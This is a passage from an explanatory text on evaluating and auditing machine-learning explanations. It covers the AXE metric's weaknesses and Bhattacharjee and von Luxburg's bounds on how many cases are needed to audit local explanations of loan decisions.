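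The last column of the table shows why an AXE score needs a baseline. The features in that column play no part in the models' decisions, yet explanations that named one still scored between 0.53 and 0.79 across the ten models. One likely reason is that when a model gives most people the same output, predictions based on an irrelevant feature are still right most of the time. A lender who reported a score of 0.79 without this baseline could make a worthless explanation look good.

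A more serious problem is that AXE measures whether a feature *predicts* the output, not whether the model *uses* it. If a column is an exact copy of the one the model uses, naming either gives the same score. In Rudin's example, race could score well for a model that uses only age and criminal history. The reverse case is worse for detecting fairwashing, because when a model does use race, an explanation that names a neighbourhood closely correlated with race could score almost as well as one that names race. The experiment did not test this, because its foils predicted the output much less well than the protected feature did. The principle of using only real data makes the problem hard to avoid, because real data may contain no rows in which one feature varies without the other.

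When n is too small, AXE can underrate a correct explanation if some features matter only in combination. If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, neither bit alone predicts the output, and a correct explanation scores no better than guessing until n is at least 2. Rawal and colleagues suggest averaging over all values of n. AXE also ignores the signs of the scores, so telling an applicant that a problem helped when it hurt does not lower the AXE result.

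They criticise comparisons with known importance scores because many different explanations can receive the same score. AXE also gives the same score to all explanations that select the same n features. The published steps also don't exclude the instance from its own neighbours. If k is 1 and the instance isn't excluded, it will usually be its own nearest neighbour, and any explanation will then get a perfect score.

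The score for a single explanation can rest on very little evidence. Rawal and colleagues scored four methods' explanations of the same diabetes prediction and reported 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for integrated gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for gradients. They used five neighbours, so the difference between SHAP and integrated gradients appears to be one patient. A low score may mean that the explanation chose the wrong features, but it may also mean that the dataset contains few similar patients or that n or k is badly chosen.

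### Auditing without access to the model

The tests described so far require the tester to run the model, or at least to have its outputs for a large dataset. Rejected loan applicants have only their own decisions and the explanations they received, and the lender has a reason to make those explanations look good. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether applicants could check the explanations by pooling this information.

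In their framework, a local explanation has two parts: a region Rₓ around the instance x, and a simple classifier gₓ that is supposed to match the model f inside the region. A lender might say, for example, that it rejects anyone with at least three missed payments and more than five recent inquiries. The region contains everyone who meets those conditions, and the simple classifier always outputs "reject". The error of one explanation is

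local loss = share of real cases in Rₓ for which gₓ and f disagree

The auditor chooses a threshold γ at which local loss becomes unacceptable and tries to estimate the share of all the lender's explanations with a loss of at least γ. The auditor receives n randomly chosen cases, with the model's output and the explanation for each, but cannot submit new cases.

The most important quantity is the locality, λ, which is the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. If every region contains 1% of applicants, an auditor with 10,000 cases can expect about 100 in each, enough to roughly estimate the region's local loss. If every region contains only one in a million applicants, the expected number of other applicants in a region is 0.01. Almost every explanation then covers nobody in the sample except the person who received it, so the auditor cannot check it against other cases.

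Pooling results from many regions does not necessarily help. Suppose each region contains one case from the sample. Each of one lender's explanations is wrong for 10% of the people it covers. Another lender's explanations are perfect in half of the regions and wrong for 20% of people in the other half. The auditor will see errors in about 10% of cases from either lender. But if an explanation is unacceptable when it is wrong for more than 15% of people, none of the first lender's explanations are unacceptable, while half of the second's are. Only regions with at least two cases could reveal the difference, because two cases from the same region would both be errors twice as often for the second lender. The proof extends this idea to lenders that look identical until the auditor has many cases from the same region.

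The main theorem states that for any auditing procedure, there is some model and some set of explanations with locality λ that defeat it unless the auditor has more than

n = c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases. Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. With that many cases or fewer, the estimate is outside the tolerances with a probability of at least one in three. For small ε, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ. With the constants from the proof and a tolerance of 0.01, making the regions ten times smaller multiplies the bound by about eight.

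Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that works when the regions are large. It splits the cases in two and uses one half to check the explanations of the other. The number of cases it needs grows as

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold and ε₂ is the tolerance on the final estimate. Even this can be a lot. With λ = 0.01, γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01, the formula gives 260,000 cases before constants and logarithmic factors.

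### How small the regions are

When a model has many features, an accurate local explanation may cover only a tiny fraction of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear explanation has a flat boundary, which can approximate a sphere only over a small region. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation in a ball around it either is wrong for at least one-sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is 1 in 27 with four features and about 1 in 1.2 billion with 20.

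This is a single artificial example, and real data may be easier. The main theorem also excludes some simple data. It assumes that no group of cases shares the same values for every feature, which is roughly true when at least one feature is a continuous measurement. In the loan example, each of four problems is either present or absent, so there are only 16 possible applicants and the regions cannot shrink indefinitely.

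Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users "are never in the position to audit explanations". That is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that some explanations will defeat any given auditor. They also accept that explanations with large regions can be checked on tables with few features. An applicant can expose a false claim without an accurate estimate. If a lender says it rejects everyone in a region, one approved applicant from that region disproves the claim, though such an applicant is unlikely to turn up when the region is tiny.

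The framework requires the lender to say where each explanation applies, but many methods do not specify this. SHAP has no clear region or simple classifier, so the theorem does not cover it. LIME has a neighbourhood, but an applicant who receives only a list of weights does not know how large that neighbourhood is.

An applicant with a single explanation can check only whether it agrees with the decision they received, and a lender can easily invent one that does. A regulator that can query the model can also test the explanation on realistic cases it creates inside the region. If 100 such cases all agree with the explanation, the regulator can be 95% confident that the local loss is below about 3%, provided the lender uses the same model for real applicants. This would establish the explanation's fidelity in that region, but not its faithfulness.

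A high local loss, like low fidelity in rule extraction, does not indicate a fault in the model. The simple classifier may be wrong, or the lender may have claimed too large a region for it. The loss may also be high by chance if the auditor has only a few cases from the region.
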